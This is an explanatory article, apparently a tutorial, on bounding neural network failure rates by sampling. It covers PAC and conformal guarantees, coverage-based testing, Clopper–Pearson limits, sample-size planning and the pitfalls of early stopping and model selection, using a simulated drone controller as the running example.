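# Verifying neural network safety by sampling, and the guarantees of conformal and PAC methods

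## What is claimed when a neural network is verified by sampling

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights that are learned from data. Nobody writes down the rule that the trained network follows, so the rule cannot be checked by reading it. Neural network verification tries to establish in some other way that the network meets a stated requirement, such as that a flight controller avoids obstacles or that a car's vision system does not miss a pedestrian when the camera image is noisy. Some methods analyse the weights and try to prove that the requirement holds. Others run the network on randomly drawn inputs, record the failures, and use the results to calculate an upper limit on how often the network fails.

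Verifying a neural network by sampling may involve exactly the same computation as ordinary testing. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, distinguishes the two because testing and simulation give no formal guarantee, while statistical verification gives a probabilistic one. They differ in what the tester claims from the results and in the conditions that make the claim true.

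### The parts of a claim

For example, a tester might simulate 1,000 flights of a drone with a neural controller, a network that turns sensor readings into steering commands. Before each flight, the tester randomly draws the drone's starting position, the positions of the obstacles and the wind conditions. The simulator runs the flight to its end and records the smallest distance between the drone and any obstacle. The flight fails if that distance is under 1 metre.

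Any claim about this drone concerns one fixed network. If the engineers retrain the controller after looking at the results, the 1,000 flights are evidence only about the old controller. A subtler version of this problem arises with randomized smoothing, which combines a network's answers over many noisy copies of an input. *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on verifying a widely used family of object detectors, points out that the guarantee from smoothing applies to the smoothed network, so someone who deploys the original has no guarantee.

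The claim also needs a safety property, which is a condition that a program can check on each run. The workshop report's examples range from "a quadrotor does not hit the ceiling" to "bad things do not happen", and a simulator can check only the first of these. It can also check the 1-metre rule.

The claim also specifies the inputs, either as a set or as a probability distribution. For the drone, one input is all the conditions for one flight, so a thousand flights give a thousand samples. The network may issue hundreds of steering commands per flight, but these don't count as separate samples, because a drone that is 2 metres from a wall now will be about 2 metres from it a tenth of a second later.

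The last part of the claim is the verdict, which can be inconclusive even when the test is valid. *ProCerDCL* (2026), a method for checking what compilers do to deep-learning models when they optimise them, can output Yes, No or None. Yes means that the failure probability is at most a chosen threshold, and No means that it is above a second, slightly higher one. The chances of a false Yes and of a false No are each at most δ. The output is None if the permitted number of samples runs out first, and the method does not bound how often that happens. The guarantee no longer holds if a tester treats None as a weak Yes.

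Each drone flight is recorded as a pass or fail, along with its distance from the nearest obstacle. The pass/fail records are enough to estimate the failure probability p, the chance that the controller violates the 1-metre rule under freshly drawn conditions. The distances hold more information, because a flight that cleared the nearest obstacle by 1.05 metres and one that cleared it by 12 metres both count as passes. With the distances, a tester can also use conformal prediction to estimate what clearance the drone keeps on nearly every flight.

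### Three claims of different strength

Liu and colleagues sort verification methods by what they set out to establish. Write f for the network and x for an input. The strongest claim covers a whole set C of inputs:

f is safe on x, for every x in C.

For the drone, C might contain every starting point in a hall and every wind up to 10 metres per second. A single failed flight refutes this claim, but test flights can establish it only if C is finite and the tester tries every case in it. Otherwise the claim needs a proof, which is known as deterministic verification, and the computation required rises steeply with the size of the network.

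The next claim replaces the set with a distribution D and allows some failures:

Pr[ f fails on x ] ≤ ε, for x drawn from D.

The left-hand side is p, so with a tolerance ε of 0.01, the claim is that at most one flight in a hundred fails. Mangal, Nori and Orso observe in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling* that one crash no longer refutes this claim. They also argue that, because training is a random process, a network is unlikely to behave correctly on its entire input space, and that a network that goes wrong only on very unlikely inputs may reasonably count as robust. That seems right when inputs arrive by chance, but the argument fails when an attacker chooses them, because the attacker has no reason to draw from D.

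This claim still contains no uncertainty about p itself. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the input space, finds safe and unsafe regions, and uses them to compute a guaranteed range for the probability of safe behaviour. According to Liu and colleagues, methods that try to establish this claim generally have to process the network's internal nodes, which keeps them from scaling to larger networks.

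Sampling gives something weaker again, the PAC guarantee ("probably approximately correct"):

Pr[ p ≤ ε ] ≥ 1−δ, over the draw of the samples.

In a PAC claim, the failure probability is at most ε with confidence at least 1−δ. In practice, the difference from the previous claim is small. *BaB-prob* (2025) is an analytical method that splits a verification problem into smaller cases, but the exact probabilities are slow to compute in high dimensions, so its implementation estimates them by random sampling. Strictly speaking, its results are therefore PAC claims. Their δ is very small, since *BaB-prob* reports confidence above 1−10⁻⁴ on nearly all of its problems.

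Papers use different letters for the tolerance and for the chance of a misleading sample. Liu and colleagues write α for the tolerance and β for the chance of a misleading sample. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses δ for the tolerance. *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences (Technical Report)* (2025), which tests whether a simple model agrees with a black-box one, uses ε for the chance of a wrong acceptance, which is more often written δ. An undefined "1−δ" in an abstract could therefore mean one minus either quantity.

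### Two layers of probability

The formula for the PAC claim has one probability inside another. Because p is a constant, it is not obvious what the outer probability is taken over.

Suppose that the drone's true failure probability is 0.3%, though nobody knows this, and that 1,000 laboratories each simulate 1,000 flights. They use the same controller and the same simulator, differing only in their random numbers. On average a laboratory records three failures, but some record seven and some record none. The probability of recording none is 0.997^1000, or about 5%, so roughly 50 laboratories record no failures.

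The inner layer is the chance p that one new flight fails, which is 0.3% in every laboratory. The outer layer is the random variation between the laboratories' samples. Each laboratory puts its count of failures into the same formula to calculate an upper limit on p. The formula has 95% confidence if, for any value of p, no more than about 50 of the 1,000 laboratories get a limit that is too low. Lindemann and colleagues distinguish the layers by giving the outer probability a subscript K, the number of samples in the draw.

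A real tester has one laboratory, and the limit it reports is either true or false. The 95% is the probability that the procedure produces a true limit, not the probability that this particular limit is true. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) traces this reading of confidence to the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in 1937, and explains it in terms of betting. Before anyone sees the data, a person can safely offer odds of 19 to 1 on the procedure, but may want to withdraw the offer after seeing the data. So "there is a 95% probability that this controller is safe enough" is a stronger statement than the calculation supports. To justify it, the tester would have to start with a probability distribution over p, as Bayesian statisticians do, and defend that choice.

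A small δ cannot make up for a large ε. With ε = 1% and δ = one in a million, it is nearly certain that no more than one flight in a hundred ends within a metre of an obstacle, but for most drones a 1% bound is too weak to be reassuring.

In some systems, the outcome is random even when the starting conditions are known, so the claim needs a further probability. For example, gusts might decide whether a flight through a known set of obstacles succeeds. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) claims with confidence 1−δ that, for at least a fraction 1−α₁ of the states, the safety condition holds with probability at least 1−α₂ over the disturbance. It establishes this by showing that the failure probability, pooled over states and disturbances, is at most α₁α₂. If more than a fraction α₁ of the states each had a failure probability above α₂,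 the pooled probability would exceed α₁α₂. So to claim that 99% of obstacle layouts are at least 99% safe, the tester has to show a pooled failure probability of at most 1 in 10,000, rather than 1 in 100.

### Independent samples and exchangeable samples

The laboratories' formula works only if the flights are i.i.d., that is, independent draws from the same distribution. Shafer and Vovk illustrate i.i.d. draws with two tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The first toss gives no information about the second, and the probabilities are 0.81 for two heads, 0.09 for heads then tails, 0.09 for tails then heads, and 0.01 for two tails.

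If we put that coin in a bag with another that lands tails 90% of the time, draw one without looking, and toss it twice, the probability is 0.41 for two heads, 0.41 for two tails, and 0.09 for each mixed result. Heads-tails is as likely as tails-heads, so the tosses are exchangeable, meaning that reordering the results doesn't change their probability. But the tosses are not independent, because a first head suggests that we drew the heads-heavy coin and raises the chance of a second head from 50% to 82%. Drawing without replacement from a finite collection, such as a log of past flights, also gives samples that are exchangeable but not independent. Successive flights would not even be exchangeable if each started with the battery charge left by the previous one, because their order would matter.

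The two-coin problem can easily arise by accident in simulation. Suppose the simulator should draw calm or windy weather for each flight with equal probability, and the controller fails on 4% of windy flights and no calm ones, so p is 2%. A programming error makes the simulator draw the weather only once per batch. Half of the laboratories then fly 1,000 calm flights, see no failures and report a limit on p well under 1%, which is false. The real confidence is therefore about 50%, although the formula's stated confidence is still 95%.

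Whether the data must be i.i.d. or only exchangeable depends on the guarantee claimed. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) explains that exchangeability is enough for a guarantee that averages over both the draw of the samples and the new input. Such a guarantee still allows an unlucky draw after which nearly every new input goes wrong. A separate confidence for the draw actually made requires i.i.d. data, because only then does a large sample reliably come close to the true distribution.

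The PAC and conformal guarantees have different histories. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, asked what a machine can learn from examples drawn from an arbitrary distribution. He required that, with high probability, the learned program be wrong on only a small part of that distribution. He used one number for both bounds but remarked that two would be more precise; those two are ε and δ. He illustrated the idea with an urn of marbles of different types. With enough draws, the probability is above 99% that the types in the sample account for at least 99% of the marbles, whatever the mix. By his formula, about 2,900 draws are enough for ten types. Verification uses the same form of guarantee without the learning, since the network is already trained. Conformal prediction began with papers by Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and co-workers in 1998 and 1999, who wanted to attach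 reliable levels of confidence to the predictions of any model. Angelopoulos and colleagues relate it to the tolerance regions that the statistician Samuel Wilks described in the early 1940s. Both methods suit neural networks because the tester only has to run the network and check the result, which is possible even when the maker keeps the weights secret. However, Mangal and colleagues note that measuring rare failures accurately may take a prohibitive number of runs.

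### Distributions from use and distributions made by the tester

Every p belongs to some distribution D, which can come from two different places. The first is actual use, where D describes the winds, obstacles and starting points that the drone will meet once people fly it. Valiant's "nature" is a distribution of this kind. It is usually unknown, and Mangal and colleagues expect testers to approximate it from whatever data they have.

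The other source of the distribution is the tester. *BaB-prob* starts from one input that the network classifies correctly, adds Gaussian noise of small variance, and checks whether the output keeps the desired margin with probability at least 0.95. Liu and colleagues define a distribution over all images within a given distance of one photograph. Such distributions are used to explore the neighbourhood of an input, not to model how cameras produce images. Under uniform sampling, ε is a share of the region's volume and does not directly indicate how often the network will fail in service.

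The failure probability found by sampling can be higher or lower than the failure rate in use. If the controller fails exactly when the wind exceeds 14 metres per second, a tester who draws wind speeds uniformly between 0 and 15 finds a failure probability of about 6.7%. At a site where only one flight in a thousand meets such wind, the failure rate is 0.1%. If the controller instead fails only when the wind is below half a metre per second, because its training data always included some breeze, uniform sampling gives 3.3%, but almost every flight in a closed warehouse fails.

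The 1,000 simulated flights are a mixed case because the tester constructs their distribution but intends it to resemble real use, perhaps by taking wind speeds from a year of records at the site. How closely it resembles real use depends on the records and on the physics in the simulator, and neither ε nor δ measures this.

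## What a diverse set of test inputs can and cannot show

The tester in the drone example draws the conditions of all 1,000 flights at random. Many engineers instead choose the test inputs themselves and try to make them as varied as possible. Concluding that a network is safe because it passes a large and varied set is empirical inference, a conclusion from passed tests without a stated bound or confidence. Varied tests can be very good at exposing failures, but passing them does not show how often the network will fail in use.

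### How testers build a varied set

The simplest method is a scenario grid. The tester lists the conditions that matter, divides each into levels, and runs the network on every combination. Five wind speeds, four obstacle densities and five starting points give 100 combinations, so 1,000 flights allow ten for each. But twelve conditions with five levels each give 244 million combinations, which is too many to run, so testers often settle for covering every pair of levels from different conditions. That takes only a few dozen flights. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for images, which don't come with a list of conditions. A second network compresses each image into a short list of features, and the tester checks which combinations of feature values the test set contains.

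Neuron coverage measures variety inside the network instead. A neuron is one of the network's small computing units, which combines numbers from other neurons and puts out a number of its own. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced the measure, which resembles the share of a program's lines that a set of tests executes:

coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t on at least one test input) / (all neurons)

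Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold t. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measured the coverage of eight networks at several thresholds. With the same images, average coverage was 86% at a threshold of 0 and 1.2% at a threshold of 0.75. This may partly explain why published figures disagree so much. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100% coverage, while in *DeepXplore* 10,000 images of handwritten digits reached only 58% to 84% on three networks.

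Huang, in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, proposes stricter criteria, adapted from a rule NASA developed for critical software that requires a separate test for every factor contributing to a decision. For a network, the tester looks for two inputs such that changing from one to the other switches one neuron on or off, switches no other neuron in its layer, and switches a chosen neuron in the next layer. Covering every possible pattern of active and inactive neurons would in effect be formal verification, but Huang puts the number of patterns above 2^10,000.

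Testers can also select for diversity directly, by measuring the distances between inputs and choosing a well-spread set. Kim and colleagues grouped the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, into 40 clusters and took one image from each. By that measure, the 40 images represented the variety of the full test set.

Adversarial search starts from an input the network handles correctly and changes it step by step until the network fails. Attacks on image classifiers calculate which small changes to the pixels will increase the network's error most. For the drone, the recorded distances can guide the search. If a flight cleared an obstacle by 1.05 metres, the tester shifts the wind slightly and reruns the flight.

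### What directed search does better than random sampling

Suppose the controller fails on one flight in 100,000, when a side gust hits the drone between two closely spaced obstacles. A random sample of 1,000 flights has about a 1% chance of including such a flight, and the tester would need about 300,000 flights for a 95% chance. A search that begins with the narrowest passes and varies the gusts might find the failure in a few hundred flights. *Science of Safe AI* similarly contrasts statistical guarantees, which may miss rare events, with falsification, a directed search for violations that aims to find them.

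A single failure also refutes the claim that the network is safe on every input in a set, however rarely the failing input occurs. Anyone can replay the failure, and engineers can study it to find the cause. Random sampling is an inefficient way to find failures, because most of the flights it tests are unlikely to fail.

The failure does have to be genuine. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, describes a study in which automatically generated test inputs often no longer matched their original labels. If a program distorts a handwritten 4 until people read it as a 9, a network that classifies it as a 9 has not failed. The equivalent for the drone would be a simulated gust that real weather cannot produce.

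### Whether coverage and diversity track failures

When testers use coverage to decide which inputs to add or when to stop, they assume that tests with higher coverage find more failures. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) challenged this assumption early on, arguing that the failures credited to high coverage more likely came from the adversarial search used to reach that coverage.

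Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the assumption by modifying two standard attacks to activate more neurons while still trying to cause errors. They used these attacks to build 2,095 test sets for networks that classify images or steer a car, then compared each set's coverage with the share of its images on which the network failed. Only 2 of 64 correlations were strong and positive, and 33 were negative. As the researchers put more weight on activating neurons, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% to 35%. Some of this fall is expected, because the added objective competes with the original one. The experiment is therefore better evidence against maximising coverage than against using it to describe an existing test set.

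In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) examined the descriptive use on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. For the classification tasks, they took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered copies of each. One copy had small changes to characters or words that left the model's answer the same. For the other, an attack made similar changes until the answer was wrong. If coverage tracks errors, the copies that caused errors should raise it more than the harmless ones.

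Coverage criteria barely distinguished error-causing texts from harmless ones. One criterion counts neurons whose outputs fall outside their expected range. On one class of models, adding the error-causing copies raised it by 22.1 percentage points, and adding the harmless ones raised it by 21.6. Across all the models and criteria, the average difference was about 0.3 points. The difference was statistically significant in many settings, but it is far too small to help a tester judge how many failures a set contains. Almost all of the increase came from the texts being new. Coverage was better at measuring variety. It reflected the spread of the inputs in 26 of 33 configurations and the mix of categories in 30.

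Kim and colleagues question whether coverage, diversity and the power to reveal faults should go together. A test set of only extreme cases might reveal many faults and still have low coverage. They examine Neural Coverage, which scores a test set by how widely the neurons' outputs vary. Its designers had assumed that ordinary test images must reveal faults better than images with small perturbations that leave the network's answers unchanged. Kim and colleagues made 101 versions of a network with deliberate mistakes and checked how many each set could detect. The ordinary images detected 44 and the perturbed images 46. That gap is too small to show that perturbed images are better, but it contradicts the designers' assumption. They also found that shuffling the same images changed the Neural Coverage score by up to 10.42%.

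The evidence for diversity among the inputs themselves is more favourable. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) found that test sets with greater geometric diversity, a measure of how widely the inputs' features are spread, detected more faults. Geometric diversity predicted fault detection better than neuron coverage did, though the experiments used only image networks. Guo and colleagues also report some success for surprise coverage, which compares the network's internal response to a test input with its responses to the training data, but they cite experiments in which gradient-based attacks found more errors than coverage-guided search. These results support using both diverse inputs and direct attacks to look for failures, and they give little reason to stop testing when neuron coverage reaches a target.

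### Why passing the set gives no failure rate

Even a diversity measure that tracked failures perfectly would not give the failure probability p, because the tester did not draw the inputs from the distribution that defines p. In the experiment by Harel-Canada and colleagues, the average share of failures was 65% or 35%, depending on one setting of the attack. Neither figure measures how often the networks fail on ordinary images.

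The size of a test set can be just as misleading. Kim and colleagues discuss a set of 10,000 images that other researchers made by adding random noise to 100 originals. The set might help a tester study the effects of noise, but it contains only 100 independent examples of what a camera might see.

Now suppose that a tester divides drone flights into ten scenario types, such as open fields, forests and warehouses, and simulates 100 flights of each. Five flights fail, all of them in the same type: flights between tall buildings. The pooled failure rate is 5 in 1,000, or 0.5%. Within the affected type it is 5%, and in the other nine it is zero. If we take these observed rates at face value, the failure rate in use depends on how often the drone flies between tall buildings:

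| Share of flights between tall buildings | Failure rate in use |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005% |
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2.5% |

The test results are the same in every row, yet the highest rate is 500 times the lowest. The pooled rate is correct only if a tenth of real flights take place between tall buildings, the share the tester happened to give them. Running 100,000 flights of each type would measure the pooled rate more precisely, but that rate would still describe the tester's mixture of flights.

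### Repairing the estimate with sampling weights

If the tester knows how common each type is in use, the repair is simple. Let w₁ to w₁₀ be the types' shares of real flights and p₁ to p₁₀ their failure probabilities. Then

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₀p₁₀

The tester estimates each type's failure probability from its own 100 flights and multiplies it by that type's share.

The same calculation can be done by weighting each flight by its type's share of flights in use divided by that type's share of the test. Flights between tall buildings make up 10% of the test. If they make up 0.1% of flights in use, each has a weight of 0.01, so the five failures count as 0.05 failures in 1,000 flights, a failure rate of 0.005%. If they make up half of flights in use, each has a weight of 5, so the five failures count as 25, a rate of 2.5%.

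For this weighting to work, the types must not overlap, and together they must include every flight that can occur in use. Within each type, the tester must also draw flights at random, with the same frequencies as in use. If the tester picks the 100 hardest forest flights, the weight for forests corrects for the number of forest flights but not for their difficulty. If the simulator never produces rain, no weight can make up for the missing rainy flights.

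The weighted estimate can also be much less certain than it looks. Suppose the tall buildings make up 0.1% of use and open fields 90%. The estimate of 0.005% then depends mainly on 100 open-field flights without a failure. If open-field flights failed 3% of the time, the overall failure rate would be about 2.7%, but 100 flights without a failure would still happen about once in 20 attempts. A tester who wants a tight bound on p should therefore give open fields far more than a tenth of the flights.

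Hand-picked inputs have no weights because nobody knows the probability of their selection. An engineer might test a flight towards a glass wall at sunset. We may be able to estimate how often such flights occur in use, but not how likely she was to think of this one, and we can't say whether she chose it because it looked dangerous. The same is true of the prompts a red team writes to provoke failures in a language model. In an adversarial search, each input depends on the network's outputs on earlier ones, and the searcher usually can't calculate the probability of reaching it. Assigning weights afterwards doesn't make any of these inputs random samples.

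### Finding faults and estimating reliability

Software engineers distinguish between testing to find faults and testing to estimate reliability. A tester looking for faults should follow every hunch, return to places where the program has already failed, and change plans as results come in. Estimating reliability instead requires the tester to set hunches aside and sample inputs at the frequencies at which they occur in use. Mangal and colleagues point out that standard testing techniques are unsuitable for checking a probabilistic property because they search for counterexamples.

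Finding and fixing many faults may barely improve reliability. A search might find 20 faults in the drone controller, each affecting one flight in ten million, with no overlap, but miss a fault that affects one flight in 200. Repairing all 20 would lower the failure probability by two in a million and leave it at about 0.5%. A random sample of 1,000 flights would have a 99% chance of exposing the common fault, though it would almost certainly miss the other 20.

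Retraining a network on its failures can also do harm. Guo and colleagues describe a study in which fine-tuning, or further training, on generated failures made networks more fragile. In another study, retraining on the failures found by one search method did not fix those found by a different method. It is also hard to know when to stop searching because, according to *Science of Safe AI*, the field still lacks measures of whether a test set is adequate.

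### A procedure that uses both

A tester can search for faults first and estimate reliability afterwards, as long as the two sets of results stay separate:

1. Write down the safety property, the use distribution and the number of random flights, and reserve enough of the budget to run them.
2. Search for failures with scenario grids, diverse inputs and adversarial search. Check that each failure could really happen, and record the conditions that caused it. After every repair, rerun the recorded failures.
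3. Freeze the controller.
4. Draw new flights at random from the use distribution. Do not add interesting flights or remove awkward ones. If some types of flight need extra samples, draw at random within each type and record the weights.
5. Calculate the bound on p from the random flights alone, with a method that takes account of any weights.
6. Report the bound together with its distribution and confidence. List separately every failure that the search found and the engineers did not repair.
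7. If the engineers change the controller in response to a random flight, move the whole random sample into the search records and draw a new one.

Suppose the search used 3,000 flights and the repaired controller passes all of them, but it fails 2 of the 1,000 random flights, an observed failure rate of 0.2%. Pooling all 4,000 flights lowers the rate to 0.05%, although the controller is no safer. Pooling can also make a controller look worse than it is, if the search flights include many failures the engineers have not repaired.

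If someone finds another failure after the tester has calculated the bound, the bound remains valid because it allows for some failures. The new failure still belongs on the list, and it may be reason enough not to deploy the drone if it could kill someone or if an attacker could cause it at will.

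## Bounding the failure rate by counting failures

Once a tester has frozen the controller and flown it under randomly drawn conditions, two numbers are enough to bound the failure probability p: how many flights there were and how many failed. This is called the holdout method, because the tester holds these samples back from training. The steps are:

1. Fix the network, the safety property and the distribution of inputs.
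2. Fix the number of samples, n, and the acceptable chance δ of reporting a limit that is too low.
3. Draw n fresh samples independently from the distribution and run the network on each.
4. Count the failures, k.
5. Find the largest failure probability at which k or fewer failures would still have a chance of at least δ. That is the upper limit on p.

Statisticians call step 5 inverting the binomial tail. The binomial distribution gives the chance of each count when p is known, and the tester works backwards from the observed count to a bound on p.

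### When no flight fails

A flight passes with probability 1−p, so n independent flights all pass with probability (1−p)^n. This chance shrinks as p grows, and the limit is the value of p at which it reaches δ:

(1−p)^n = δ, so p = 1 − δ^(1/n)

For 1,000 flights and δ = 0.05, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.30%. A controller with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all 1,000 flights without a failure.

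For small p, the natural logarithm of 1−p is close to −p, so the limit is close to −ln(δ)/n. At 95% confidence, −ln(δ) is 2.996, so after n trials without a failure, p is at most about 3/n. This is the rule of three. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and for 99.9% it becomes 6.9. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out the rule for medicine in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it when they read of a complication rate of zero. They state the rule for more than 30 patients. At exactly 30, it gives 10% and the exact formula gives 9.5%.

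The limit is an upper bound on p, and it can mislead people who use it as an estimate. Suppose an old controller has a well-measured failure rate of 0.2%, and a new one has flown 1,000 times without failing, which gives it a 95% upper limit of 0.30%. Someone who compares the two numbers will keep the old controller, although it would have had only a 14% chance of flying 1,000 times without failing. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that cautious upper limits can mislead in this way when people reuse them in decisions. It recommends a Bayesian calculation with a prior based on what is already known about the event. The result depends heavily on the prior, though. After 1,000 flights without a failure, two standard priors meant to express ignorance give 95% limits of 0.30% and 0.19%. The counting limit needs no prior, which is a good reason to use it for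 a safety claim, but it's a poor basis for choosing between controllers.

### When some flights fail

With k failures, the upper limit is the value of p that solves

Σ C(n, j) p^j (1−p)^(n−j) = δ, summed over j from 0 to k

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j flights out of n. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, named after the statisticians who published it in 1934. There is no need to solve the equation by hand. As Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, show, the solution is the 1−δ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k+1 and n−k. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.95, k+1, n−k) computes it. For 1,000 flights at 95% confidence:

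| Failures | Observed failure rate | Upper limit on p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.47% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.77% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.69% |

The 1,000 laboratories, whose controller has a true p of 0.3%, show why the bound holds. The 50 or so that see no failures report a limit of 0.299%, which is just too low. Every other laboratory sees at least one failure and reports a limit of at least 0.47%, which is above p. In general, the limit is too low only when the chance of getting that count of failures or a smaller one is under δ. *COIN* (2025), which presents a method for deciding which of a model's answers to accept, includes a full proof.

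If the true p were 0.29%, no laboratory would report a false limit. Statisticians call the Clopper–Pearson bound "exact", meaning only that the confidence never falls below 1−δ, whatever the value of p. *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (Coppola and Mazo, 2025) uses the clearer term "conservatively valid".

Some common formulas don't have this property. The Wald interval, which most introductory textbooks teach, adds and subtracts a margin proportional to √(r(1−r)/n) from the observed failure rate r. If a test finds no failures, r and the margin are both zero, so the formula implies that the controller never fails. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) surveyed programs that estimate probabilities by simulation. Of the eight that handle a fixed number of runs,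 only five by default used a method with guaranteed confidence.

Many statistics packages also report a two-sided interval, which uses half of δ for a lower limit that a safety claim doesn't need. After 1,000 clean flights, the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is 0.37%, which is valid but weaker than necessary. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls the one-sided calculation the test set bound and argues that researchers should switch to it when reporting classification results.

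### How many flights to plan for

The zero-failure formula can be turned around to find the number of clean trials needed for a given tolerance:

| Claim | No failures, 95% confidence | One failure, 95% confidence | No failures, 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| p at most 1% | 299 | 473 | 688 |
| p at most 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 6,905 |
| p at most 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 | 69,075 |
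| p at most one in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million | about 6.9 million |

Demanding more confidence increases the number of flights needed much less than demanding a smaller tolerance. Cutting δ from 5% to 0.1% takes 2.3 times as many flights, while making ε ten times smaller takes ten times as many.

A controller that meets the requirement can easily fail the smallest possible test. If p is 0.5%, half of what a 1% requirement allows, the chance of 299 clean flights is only 22%. A plan of 1,049 flights with up to five failures permitted supports the same claim at the same confidence, and this controller would pass it 57% of the time. The tester has to choose between the plans before the first flight.

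Many papers use Hoeffding's inequality instead of the exact bound because it has a simple formula:

p ≤ k/n + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

After 1,000 clean flights, Hoeffding's bound gives 3.9%, thirteen times the exact limit. Its added margin is the same for any number of failures, so it must be wide enough for the worst case, a controller that fails half the time. The observed failure rate of such a controller typically varies by about 1.6 percentage points from one set of 1,000 flights to another. When p is 0.3%, it varies by only 0.17 points. Hoeffding's margin also shrinks only with the square root of n. Showing that p is at most 0.1% would take about 1.5 million clean flights, compared with 2,995 using the exact limit. *Understanding Understanding* (2024), which proposes statistical tests for question-answering systems, uses a Chernoff bound for this reason. That bound adapts to small probabilities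 but has to be computed numerically.

*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the Clopper–Pearson interval always lies inside Hoeffding's. Budde and colleagues compare the two for estimating a probability to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. Hoeffding's method needs 18,445 samples, while Clopper–Pearson needs at most 9,701. *What Are the Odds?* (2024) recommends a corrected version of the Wilson interval when about half the runs fail, but finds Clopper–Pearson tighter for failure rates near 0 and 1, where safety tests usually fall.

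A larger difference appears in *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024), a toolbox for checking whether a network's output stays inside a safe set. To check with 99.9% confidence that the output has a 99.9% chance of staying inside, one of its methods needs 3,800,452 samples and the other needs 12,510. By the table above, 6,905 clean runs would be enough. The method that needs more samples also estimates the whole distribution of distances to within 0.1 percentage points, so a drone tester could use the same flights to estimate the failure rate for 1-metre, 2-metre and 5-metre rules.

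### Stopping when the result looks good

Suppose the drone's p must be at most 1%, and the tester keeps flying until the results support that claim. The tester accepts the drone after 299 flights with no failures. Otherwise, the tester continues to 473 flights and accepts at most one failure, or to 628 and accepts at most two. Each rule has a false-claim rate of at most 5% if the tester chooses it in advance and uses only that rule. But if the tester applies them in turn and p is just above 1%, the chance of a false claim is 7.6% after two checks and 9.3% after three, and it grows with each further check.

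This mistake is common in software. Budde and colleagues found ten programs that can choose the number of runs as they go, but only two defaulted to a method that keeps its stated confidence. One of the other eight recalculates the Clopper–Pearson interval after each run and stops when it is narrow enough.

The simplest remedy is to fix n and keep to it. A tester who needs 299 clean flights can still stop at the first failure, because stopping there leads only to the verdict "not shown". If the tester wants the option of continuing, there are several ways to pay for it:

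- Share δ among the planned looks. With three looks, each gets δ/3, and the first needs 408 clean flights instead of 299.
- Use a confidence sequence, a series of limits that are all true at once with probability 1−δ, so the tester may stop at any time. One simple version gives the t-th look a share δ/(t(t+1)). These shares never add up to more than δ. If the looks come every 1,000 flights and there are no failures, the limits are 0.37% after the first look and 0.24% after the second, where a test planned for 2,000 flights would give 0.15%.
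- Spend part of δ on a rough estimate of p, then use the rest to work out how many further samples to take. Budde and colleagues recommend considering this when the tester wants an estimate of a given precision.
- Use the sequential probability ratio test, which checks after each flight whether an acceptable or an unacceptable value of p explains the record better. It can give a wrong answer without penalty if the true p lies between the two values.

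### Choosing the best of several networks

Suppose the engineers have 20 versions of the controller. They fly all 20 through the same 1,000 sets of conditions and pick one that never failed. If every version has a p of 0.30%, each has about a 5% chance of never failing, and if their failures are unrelated, there is a 64% chance that at least one never fails. Reporting 0.30% at 95% confidence for the chosen version would be wrong, because the engineers chose it for having no failures in these same tests.

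The usual correction is a union bound. The chance that at least one of the 20 limits is false is at most the sum of their separate chances, so each version gets δ/20, or 0.0025, to keep the total within δ. This raises the limit for a version with no observed failures from 0.30% to 0.60%. The limits now hold for all 20 versions at once, including whichever one the engineers pick. The limit grows slowly with the number of versions, reaching only about 1.7% for a million.

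The shares of δ don't have to be equal, but the tester must fix them before seeing the results. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two independent tests. If the tester assigns the whole 5% allowance to whichever test looks better, the actual error rate is 9.75%.

It is often better to choose the winner on the first 1,000 flights and then test it alone on 1,000 new ones. This adds only 5% to the 20,000 flights already simulated, and if the winner has no failures in the new flights, the limit returns to 0.30%.

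### Tuning on the test set

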